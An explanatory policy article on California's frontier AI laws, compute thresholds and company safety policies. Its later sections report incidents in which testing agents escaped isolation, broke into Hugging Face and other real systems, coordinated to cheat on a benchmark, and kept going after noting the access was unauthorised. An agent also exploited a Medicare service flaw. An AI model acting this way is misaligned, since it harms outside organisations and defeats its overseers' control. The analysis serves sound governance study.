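# Safety obligations for frontier AI developers and training-data transparency rules

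## Two kinds of rule for the developers of large AI models

Laws on the companies that build large AI models have so far come in two main kinds. Safety obligations require a company to assess, manage or report the dangers of its models. Training-data transparency rules require it to describe the material those models learned from. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, acted on a bill of each kind in September 2024. On 28 September he signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) to post a summary of their training data. The next day he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm.

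Newsom was not trading one bill for the other. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) announced the veto and listed AB 2013 among 17 bills on generative AI that he had signed in 30 days, on subjects ranging from sexual deepfakes to actors' digital likenesses. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to a bill that singled out models by their size and cost. He also asked a group of academics for advice on what to do instead. The California Governor's Office (2025) released their report in June 2025, and on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a safety law that the California Governor's Office (2025) described as building on that report. California now has both kinds of law,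 but for a year it had only the one about data, and some people think a government should have only that kind.

### How a model is made, and where the rules apply

A general-purpose AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages, which in practice overlap and repeat.

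Developers begin by collecting training data on an enormous scale, largely from the internet. They then remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and sometimes remove passages that contain dangerous knowledge. AB 2013 is mainly about this stage.

In pretraining, which comes next, the model works through the collected text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting the next token at each point. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of general knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Safety laws mostly define which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training, and pretraining has usually been the largest part of that computation.

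Developers refine the base model in post-training. One method, supervised fine-tuning, continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical model. Another, reinforcement learning, rewards the outputs that developers want and penalises the rest. The reward may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. AB 2013 defines training to include fine-tuning, testing and validation, so it covers more than pretraining. However, the material used in post-training may be a list of problems, a program that marks the answers, and the model's own attempts, which is quite unlike a library of documents. Post-training has also become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes capability gains since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and extra computation at the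 time of use, and less to larger models.

Developers test their models between rounds of post-training and again before release, and safety obligations apply mainly at these stages. A company might test whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A safety law can require the company to run such tests, or to publish a safety framework, which explains how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated these frameworks in 2025, when risk management in the industry was still largely voluntary.

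To release the model, the developer combines it with other software, such as a chat interface and filters that block harmful requests. It then either keeps the weights and offers access to the model, or publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them. AB 2013 requires a developer to post its documentation before it makes a system publicly available to Californians. The law therefore requires no disclosure for a model that a company uses only in-house, however capable it is. A safety obligation can be written to cover such a model, and it can also continue after release. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

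### Inputs, conduct and uses

A legislature worried about biological weapons could regulate what goes into a model, by making developers disclose whether they trained it on research into dangerous pathogens or by forbidding them to do so. It could regulate what developers do about the danger, including whether they test the model to see if it can help someone make such weapons, what they do with the results, and how well they guard the weights against theft. Or it could instead regulate what other people do with the model, by punishing anyone who uses it to make a weapon.

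Much of the American debate before SB 53 was about regulating models or uses, and hardly touched on data. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe one camp that wants to regulate uses, so that developers stay free to experiment, and another that wants to regulate models, so that the burden falls on a few developers and users stay free. They reject both as the main approach and would regulate the company instead. They point out that some of the worst failures are not properties of any model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

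They object to rules on uses partly because such rules apply only after a model has been trained. If a model develops a tendency to deceive during training, a customer who later buys access to it is unlikely to detect the tendency and may be deceived. They also think that such rules cost more than their supporters expect. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses whenever an AI system materially affected someone's access to things like credit, health care or a job. A firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that decided who saw the advertisement. A narrower bill would not cover that case, but the objection about timing would remain.

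Ball and Ramakrishnan also distinguish between which companies a law covers and what it requires of them, which debates about these laws often conflate. SB 1047 selected models by the amount of computation used to train them, and its duties concerned the developer's conduct. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how the bill selected models, which is not in itself an objection to the duties.

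### Disclosing and acting

A duty to disclose lets a company do as it likes provided that it tells someone, while a duty to act limits what it may do. SB 1047 contained a duty to act. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid certain mass-casualty or very costly outcomes, and would have let California's attorney general seek damages if they failed. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is milder. *California's Approach to AI Governance*, published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, summarises it as a law that sets transparency requirements for advanced models.

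AB 2013 and SB 53 both work largely by disclosure, so the choice between them is not simply one between transparency and safety. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about their training data, while SB 53 requires them to disclose dangers and, to some extent, manage them. According to *AB 2013*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill, wanted consumers to be able to judge how much confidence to place in an AI system. Her law does not require developers to leave anything out of their training data, though a stricter law on data could.

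The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), published a few weeks after the veto, shows how much the two kinds of disclosure differ. It was written by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about SB 1047. They proposed that companies tell the public when a model first reaches a major new capability, what goals and principles they train it to follow, and why they believe it will not cause a catastrophe. They also proposed protections for employees who report extreme risks. They expressly did not ask for proprietary details of how a company had attained a capability. A rule like AB 2013 does nearly the reverse, requiring developers to disclose part of how they made a model but nothing about the resulting model.

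Safety obligations range from disclosure to close supervision. The lightest rule Ball and Ramakrishnan describe is a duty to report risky activities and newly found dangerous capabilities. A stricter law would require a written protocol for managing risks, and a still stricter one would require a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest regime they describe is similar to the one for nuclear power stations, with operating licences and continuous inspection. California has since moved somewhat towards closer supervision. KION, a broadcaster on the state's central coast, reported on new laws meant to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

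### Training compute

AB 2013 applies to developers of any size. Safety laws usually cover only frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. These models are usually identified by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and SB 53 uses the same figure.

Outsiders who know two facts about a model can estimate its training compute with a formula that the *ÜberWeb* (2026) paper, a study of multilingual training data, calls the standard approximation:

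training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of efficient model designs, uses the same convention, with training taking roughly three times as much computation as a single prediction pass. The formula leaves out some work, notably a part that grows with the length of the passages the model reads, so it is good for estimating orders of magnitude but less reliable near a legal threshold.

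A model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the threshold.

Only active parameters, those used for a given token, count toward training compute. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Trinity Large, one of the models in the *ÜberWeb* comparison, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them for any one token. Its training on 17 trillion tokens works out to about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Qwen3-8B has a fiftieth as many parameters but uses all of them for every token, and its training on 36 trillion tokens took more compute, about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. Both totals are far below 10^26.

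Post-training makes the calculation harder. If the trillion-parameter model had trained on only 15 trillion tokens, pretraining would have taken 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. When legislators first took up compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining accounted for about 99 per cent of the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent and expected its share to rise. If its share were 15 per cent here, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.

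Reinforcement learning also takes more compute per token than the formula suggests. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass through the model to generate each attempt and another to compare the attempt with a reference copy of the model, in addition to the usual training compute. Each extra pass takes two operations per parameter, so the total is ten operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in pretraining, if the model trains on each attempt once.

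A law that sets a threshold for training computation has to specify which operations count toward it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the operations used to generate artificial training data, and whether to count twice any part of a training run that was repeated from a saved copy after a crash. They think such questions can be answered, but worry that two states will answer them differently, so that the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. They also worry that companies will arrange their accounts to stay just below the threshold. Even an exact count would measure danger only indirectly. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most of SB 1047's supporters defended its threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

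### The four positions

Supporters of safety obligations believe the law should require frontier developers to look for the dangers of their models and to answer for how they respond. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action took this view in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), calling the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

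Those who favor data transparency rules over safety obligations argue that the law should require developers to disclose what they trained on, which is a matter of record, but not to forecast harms that may never occur. Not everyone who campaigns for data disclosure goes that far. The Transparency Coalition had made AB 2013 one of its priorities, and in *Big win for AI transparency* (2024) its founders welcomed the bill's signing as a watershed for AI safety as well as for transparency.

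People who support both kinds of rule argue that they serve different purposes and that neither can replace the other. Some people want neither, and would instead let developers build what they like and apply the law to those who use the models harmfully.

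## The case for safety obligations

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out the argument for safety obligations that most later versions resemble. The large group of researchers who wrote it included some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and others at universities and research institutes, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper focused on general-purpose models that could threaten public safety and gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

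They did not think the models of 2023 could do these things at a dangerous level, but they thought a later model might, and that nobody could reliably predict which one. They therefore suggested starting with any model trained on a very large amount of computation. They mentioned 10^26 operations, which later became California's threshold, as a figure that perhaps no model had yet reached.

### Three problems

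Anderljung and colleagues first argue that it is hard to know what a model can do. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add computation and data, but its ability at a particular task can improve suddenly. They cite arithmetic puzzles, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples. Some researchers dispute that these jumps are real, but a model's abilities would be hard to know even without them, because a general-purpose model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could test. Its abilities also grow after release. Customers fine-tune it on their own data, programmers connect it to search engines and other tools, and users discover better ways of asking, such as telling it to reason step by step, which makes it better at solving problems. So although tests before release can show that a model is dangerous, a model that passes them may still become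 dangerous later.

Even a known danger is hard to control. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. Developers cannot remove every ability that someone might misuse. A model that writes good advertising copy can also write good propaganda, and the harm often depends on circumstances that developers never see.

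Capabilities also spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train but very little to run, so many more people could misuse one than build one. Some developers publish their models' weights, and others may have theirs stolen. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Reproducing a model from scratch takes longer. Outside researchers needed about two years to match AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Anderljung and colleagues warn that these examples may not be typical.

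Each problem makes the others worse. A company might release a model without knowing of a dangerous ability, guard against the wrong misuses, and learn of its mistake only when it can no longer recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues therefore would not rely on regulating how models are used. Rules for hospitals or power companies cover users who are easy to find and mostly willing to comply, unlike criminals and hostile governments. Anderljung and colleagues also want duties to begin during development, because someone could steal a model before its release and because companies use new models internally first.

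The weakest part of the argument in 2023 was its premise about how severe the risks would be. Anderljung and colleagues were asking governments to prepare for a danger that might not arrive. They had evidence of rapid progress and of forecasts that had proved too low, but could not point to a model with the capabilities they feared.

### Who pays for an accident

The three problems would give a careful developer a lot to do, but they do not show that a law is needed to make it act, since a company has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. Supporters answer with an economic argument about negative externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. Anderljung and colleagues mention this risk only briefly.

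Suppose a precaution costs C and lowers the probability of an accident by r. The accident would do total harm H, of which the developer would bear a share s. The precaution is worth its cost to society when

C < r × H,

but it is worth its cost to the developer only when

C < r × s × H.

Suppose delaying a model to test it further costs $200 million and makes a $100 billion accident one percentage point less likely. The delay is worth $1 billion to society, five times its cost. But if the developer has only $10 billion to lose, the delay is worth just $100 million to it, and it would do better financially to release the model without the extra testing. Lawsuits can make the developer bear more of the harm, but only up to what it and its insurers can pay. The accidents that most worry supporters would cost far more than that.

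Competition widens the gap. If customers leave for a rival during the delay, the developer also loses their business. Society loses much less, because most of that money goes to another company. A law that imposes the same delay on every rival removes this loss, so a company might sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. But the law only prevents losses to the rivals it covers, and a state or national law leaves foreign competitors free to go ahead.

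Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one company paused for safety while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

### Promises that a company can revise

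Companies could try to solve the problem with public promises. Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary standards were a useful start and often became the basis for later laws, but were probably not enough for frontier models. Anthropic's policy has since become one of the main examples used to argue both for and against relying on voluntary standards.

Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. In October 2024, Anthropic restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that this included a commitment to pause.

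Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment. Anthropic now promised to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it was clearly ahead of every competitor, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If all competitors with similarly capable models could make such an argument, it would wait until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. It did not promise to delay if several companies had similarly capable models and one of them was careless, which is the situation to expect if the argument about competition is right.

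Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Second, it had hoped that governments would respond as the dangers became clearer, but politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, it doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which concluded that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

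A law could help with the second and third of these difficulties, because a government can act itself and can bind every company at once. But a law would not make an ambiguous test result clearer. If Anthropic's own staff could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, a regulator might struggle too.

Anthropic credits the old policy with leading it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, as part of the stronger safeguards it introduced in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. In 2026, Anthropic kept or added several measures, including published safety goals, reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some cases. But the goals are not binding, and the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy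 v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he gave it credit for admitting this openly.

One company's revision shows that a voluntary promise can lapse before it is needed, and that a company can have understandable reasons for letting it lapse. Supporters of safety obligations consider this the best argument for putting such promises into law, though a single case does not prove that voluntary promises always fail.

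### What supporters would put into law

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to build a regulatory system with three parts. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would develop safety standards. Regulators would learn what was happening inside companies through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protections. An authority would enforce the standards, for example by fining companies that broke them. They thought developers should at least test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether they can control it, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and repeat the assessment when new information appears.

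The strictest measure they considered was requiring a licence to release a frontier model, or even to develop one, like the permission a company needs to sell a drug or fly an experimental aircraft. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also worried that early rules would write immature methods into law and burden safety research as well as other work.

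Two years later Anthropic proposed something much lighter. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called for a law, at state, federal or international level, that would apply only to the largest developers. As examples of where to draw the line, it suggested annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each covered company would have to:

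- write and publish a framework for assessing and reducing serious risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm and harm from models acting on their own against their developers' intentions;
- certify that it was following the framework;
- publish a summary of its tests, their results and its safeguards when it released a model, and update this after any substantial change.

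The company could redact sensitive details, but lying about its compliance would be illegal. Anthropic expected this ban to give existing whistleblower protections a specific violation to cover. It opposed detailed government technical standards because testing methods go out of date within months.

Anthropic also argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. Its proposal would have required a company to publish a framework and follow it, but the company could still have decided most of the framework's contents. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its commitment to pause under the proposal, provided that it published the new version and told the truth about it.

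By February 2026 Anthropic was recommending more than disclosure. In its revised policy, it said the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. This is closer to what Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

### OpenAI's Critical designation

Supporters now have evidence beyond forecasts for one of the four dangers on the 2023 list. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing.

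On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation, its first, in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also counts if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, the level below, only in February.

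Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included material from the test, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and discovered two unknown flaws during the test. In separate assessments led by experts, it found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

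OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and a claim to have built an exceptionally powerful model can also be good publicity. But the designation also had drawbacks for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release and planned to limit its most advanced cyber capabilities at first to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also warned customers that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

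The episode supports the claim that a dangerous capability can arrive quickly and that developers have to test for it. It is weaker evidence that a law is needed to make developers test, since OpenAI did so under its own framework and published the result. It also illustrates how hard it is to control a capable model after release. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which is why OpenAI adds separate filters and monitoring.

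### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack when run as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure what they could do, and relied on isolating them from the internet. The agents got around the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release.

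According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys.

OpenAI found that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, although most of the agents were supposed to be working alone. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and continued anyway. Earlier training may have encouraged this, because in some cases it had rewarded models for getting results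 by forbidden means. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security.

This is strong evidence that models can act outside their authorised scope without a malicious user. It is also evidence that a developer can miss what its models are doing. One of OpenAI's teams noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the company repaired the affected system and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

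Most of what is known about those early signs comes from OpenAI itself. It asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a 91-page report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings came earlier, in May and June.

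A law might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI already had a safety framework, a monitoring tool and staff who received the alert, so a rule requiring them would have changed little. An outside inspector, or a specific duty to contain models during testing, might have led someone to stop the test in June, but nobody can know. SB 53 was already in force, but its disclosure rules did not cover the incident.

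OpenAI's response also complicates the argument about competition, because it shows that companies sometimes slow down alone, at least briefly and after an embarrassing failure. The company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed its largest run until 28 August, although its rivals had not promised to wait.

The incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran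 on 15 real systems.

The behaviour was rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. It also had a more innocent explanation than the break-in at Hugging Face. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

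The models responded differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in its written reasoning and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal test model, stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but cautions that three isolated cases are not an experiment. OpenAI reports a similar improvement. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. If these results hold in real use, better training may reduce the problem that supporters want the law to address.

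The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also seen the behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to the institute's 4 August report that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Like Anthropic in its own tests, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. But it had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection cannot explain this case.

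An incident in Australia suggests that agents may break into systems even when their task, unlike those in these tests, does not involve hacking. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent was looking for public statistics on spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it could not get them in the normal way, it exploited a flaw in the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened internal files. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'* reports that the agent did not access individual patient records.

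OpenAI says that it discovered this in mid-August, about two months later, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. It has since disclosed that its models also gained unauthorised access to other Australian public services. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its initial responses had fallen short. The delay matters to the economic argument as well as the safety one, because an outside organisation bore the risk while the developer decided when to tell it.

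None of these incidents caused deaths, and the harm was small compared with the catastrophes that supporters of safety obligations usually cite. For mass-casualty harm, supporters still rely mainly on the possibility that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, for which the evidence is less clear. Anthropic says that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that these tests do not show that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial that it supported also had ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished.

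## What the safety laws require

A legislature can require safer models through broad principles or specific rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle. A specific rule would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a named protocol, or to fine-tune their models with a named method.

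Companies and regulators can easily tell whether someone has followed a specific rule. But specific rules go out of date quickly, and a company may follow every one without making its models any safer. Principles adapt better, and they suit a government that does not yet know which precautions work. However, someone has to judge what "safe" means in each case, so developers are less certain of their duties and enforcement costs more.

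Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mainly with principles and moving towards specific rules over time. They assumed that the risks were poorly understood, that many safety practices were still new, and that developers were best placed to improve those practices. In their view, a regulator with limited knowledge can judge a company's practices better than it can write detailed rules. They also assumed that developers' incentives differed from the public interest, so they wanted regulators and outside organisations to watch closely how companies applied the principles, and governments to build expertise urgently. If a government adopts principles without this oversight and expertise, companies decide for themselves what counts as safe.

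SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. It does not impose a general duty to make models safe or set a testing protocol. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that a draft of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers would only have to explain whether and how they dealt with catastrophic risks. However, SB 53 is quite specific about paperwork, with deadlines in days and hours.

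### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The law therefore covers a company once it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. SB 53 would therefore cover the model described earlier that passed the threshold only because of post-training. The definition does not mention operations used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run after a crash, the two cases that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan.

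Stricter duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because revenue is the only test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would not count as large, even if it had the world's most capable model. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have let legislators cover such a company based on its research spending.

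*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires both large and smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about each model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If they fail to do so, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from the large developers.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general update them by regulation, making it easier to keep up with changes in how companies train models.

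### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 is concerned only with catastrophic risk, which it defines by both the size of the harm and how the harm comes about. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer's activities must contribute materially to that harm, and the incident must involve a frontier model that does at least one of the following:

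- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition requires both a harm of a certain size and certain behaviour by the model, though the Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists them as if either were enough. A model that discriminated against thousands of job applicants would therefore fall outside the definition. A model that gave a poisoner information already available elsewhere in much the same form would also fall outside it, because the Legislature expressly excluded that case. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

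The threshold for casualties is lower than it once was. The committee's July 2025 analysis describes a draft that required more than 100 deaths.

### The framework and the release report

Every large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. The ten topics the law lists for the framework are a fair guide to what such documents usually contain.

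Most frameworks start with thresholds, describing the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and how the company will test for them, as OpenAI does with its High and Critical levels. The company then explains what safeguards it will apply at each threshold, and how it will review the test results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the use of outside evaluators, protection of unreleased weights against theft, responses to critical safety incidents, and risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Finally, it must explain how the company takes account of recognised standards, when it will update the framework, and who inside the company makes sure that staff follow it.

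The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each of these topics, so it could apparently satisfy the requirement about outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them. But *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for employees of AI companies, points out that the commitments in a framework are legally binding and that breaking one can lead to a fine (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

Holding companies to their own published promises gives them a reason to be vague, because precise promises carry more legal risk. Suppose one company promises to give outside testers twenty working days with every new model before release, while another promises "appropriate" time. If both allow three days, the first has clearly broken the law, while the second can argue that three days was appropriate. Publication also encourages precision, since customers, journalists and rivals can compare the two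 documents, but that pressure depends on someone reading them.

A company can also change its commitments. If the change is material, the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not require permission or advance notice.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with a website and a means of contact. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include all this in the longer document, often called a system card, that many companies already publish with a model.

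Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without undermining that protection, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Release means making a model available for outsiders to use, so a company need not publish a transparency report on a model it uses only in-house. Instead, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose in writing.

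### Incidents, employees and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and theft or unauthorised alteration of a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury. A single injury is enough for loss of control to count. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, this law would not require the developer to report the theft unless someone was physically harmed. This omission is strange, since supporters of safety obligations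 worry about theft precisely because the harm may come much later.

The last kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not require any injury, and deception in tests designed to provoke it does not count.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public may never see them. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about them once a year, starting on 1 January 2027. The office and the attorney general may also send reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

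Employee protections matter because so much of this depends on what companies disclose. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to stop them from doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the claim. These protections do not list disclosures to journalists. Kodama and Chen note that an older California law protects all employees in the state who report a legal violation to the authorities, so a salesperson who discovers that the company has ignored its framework also has some protection.

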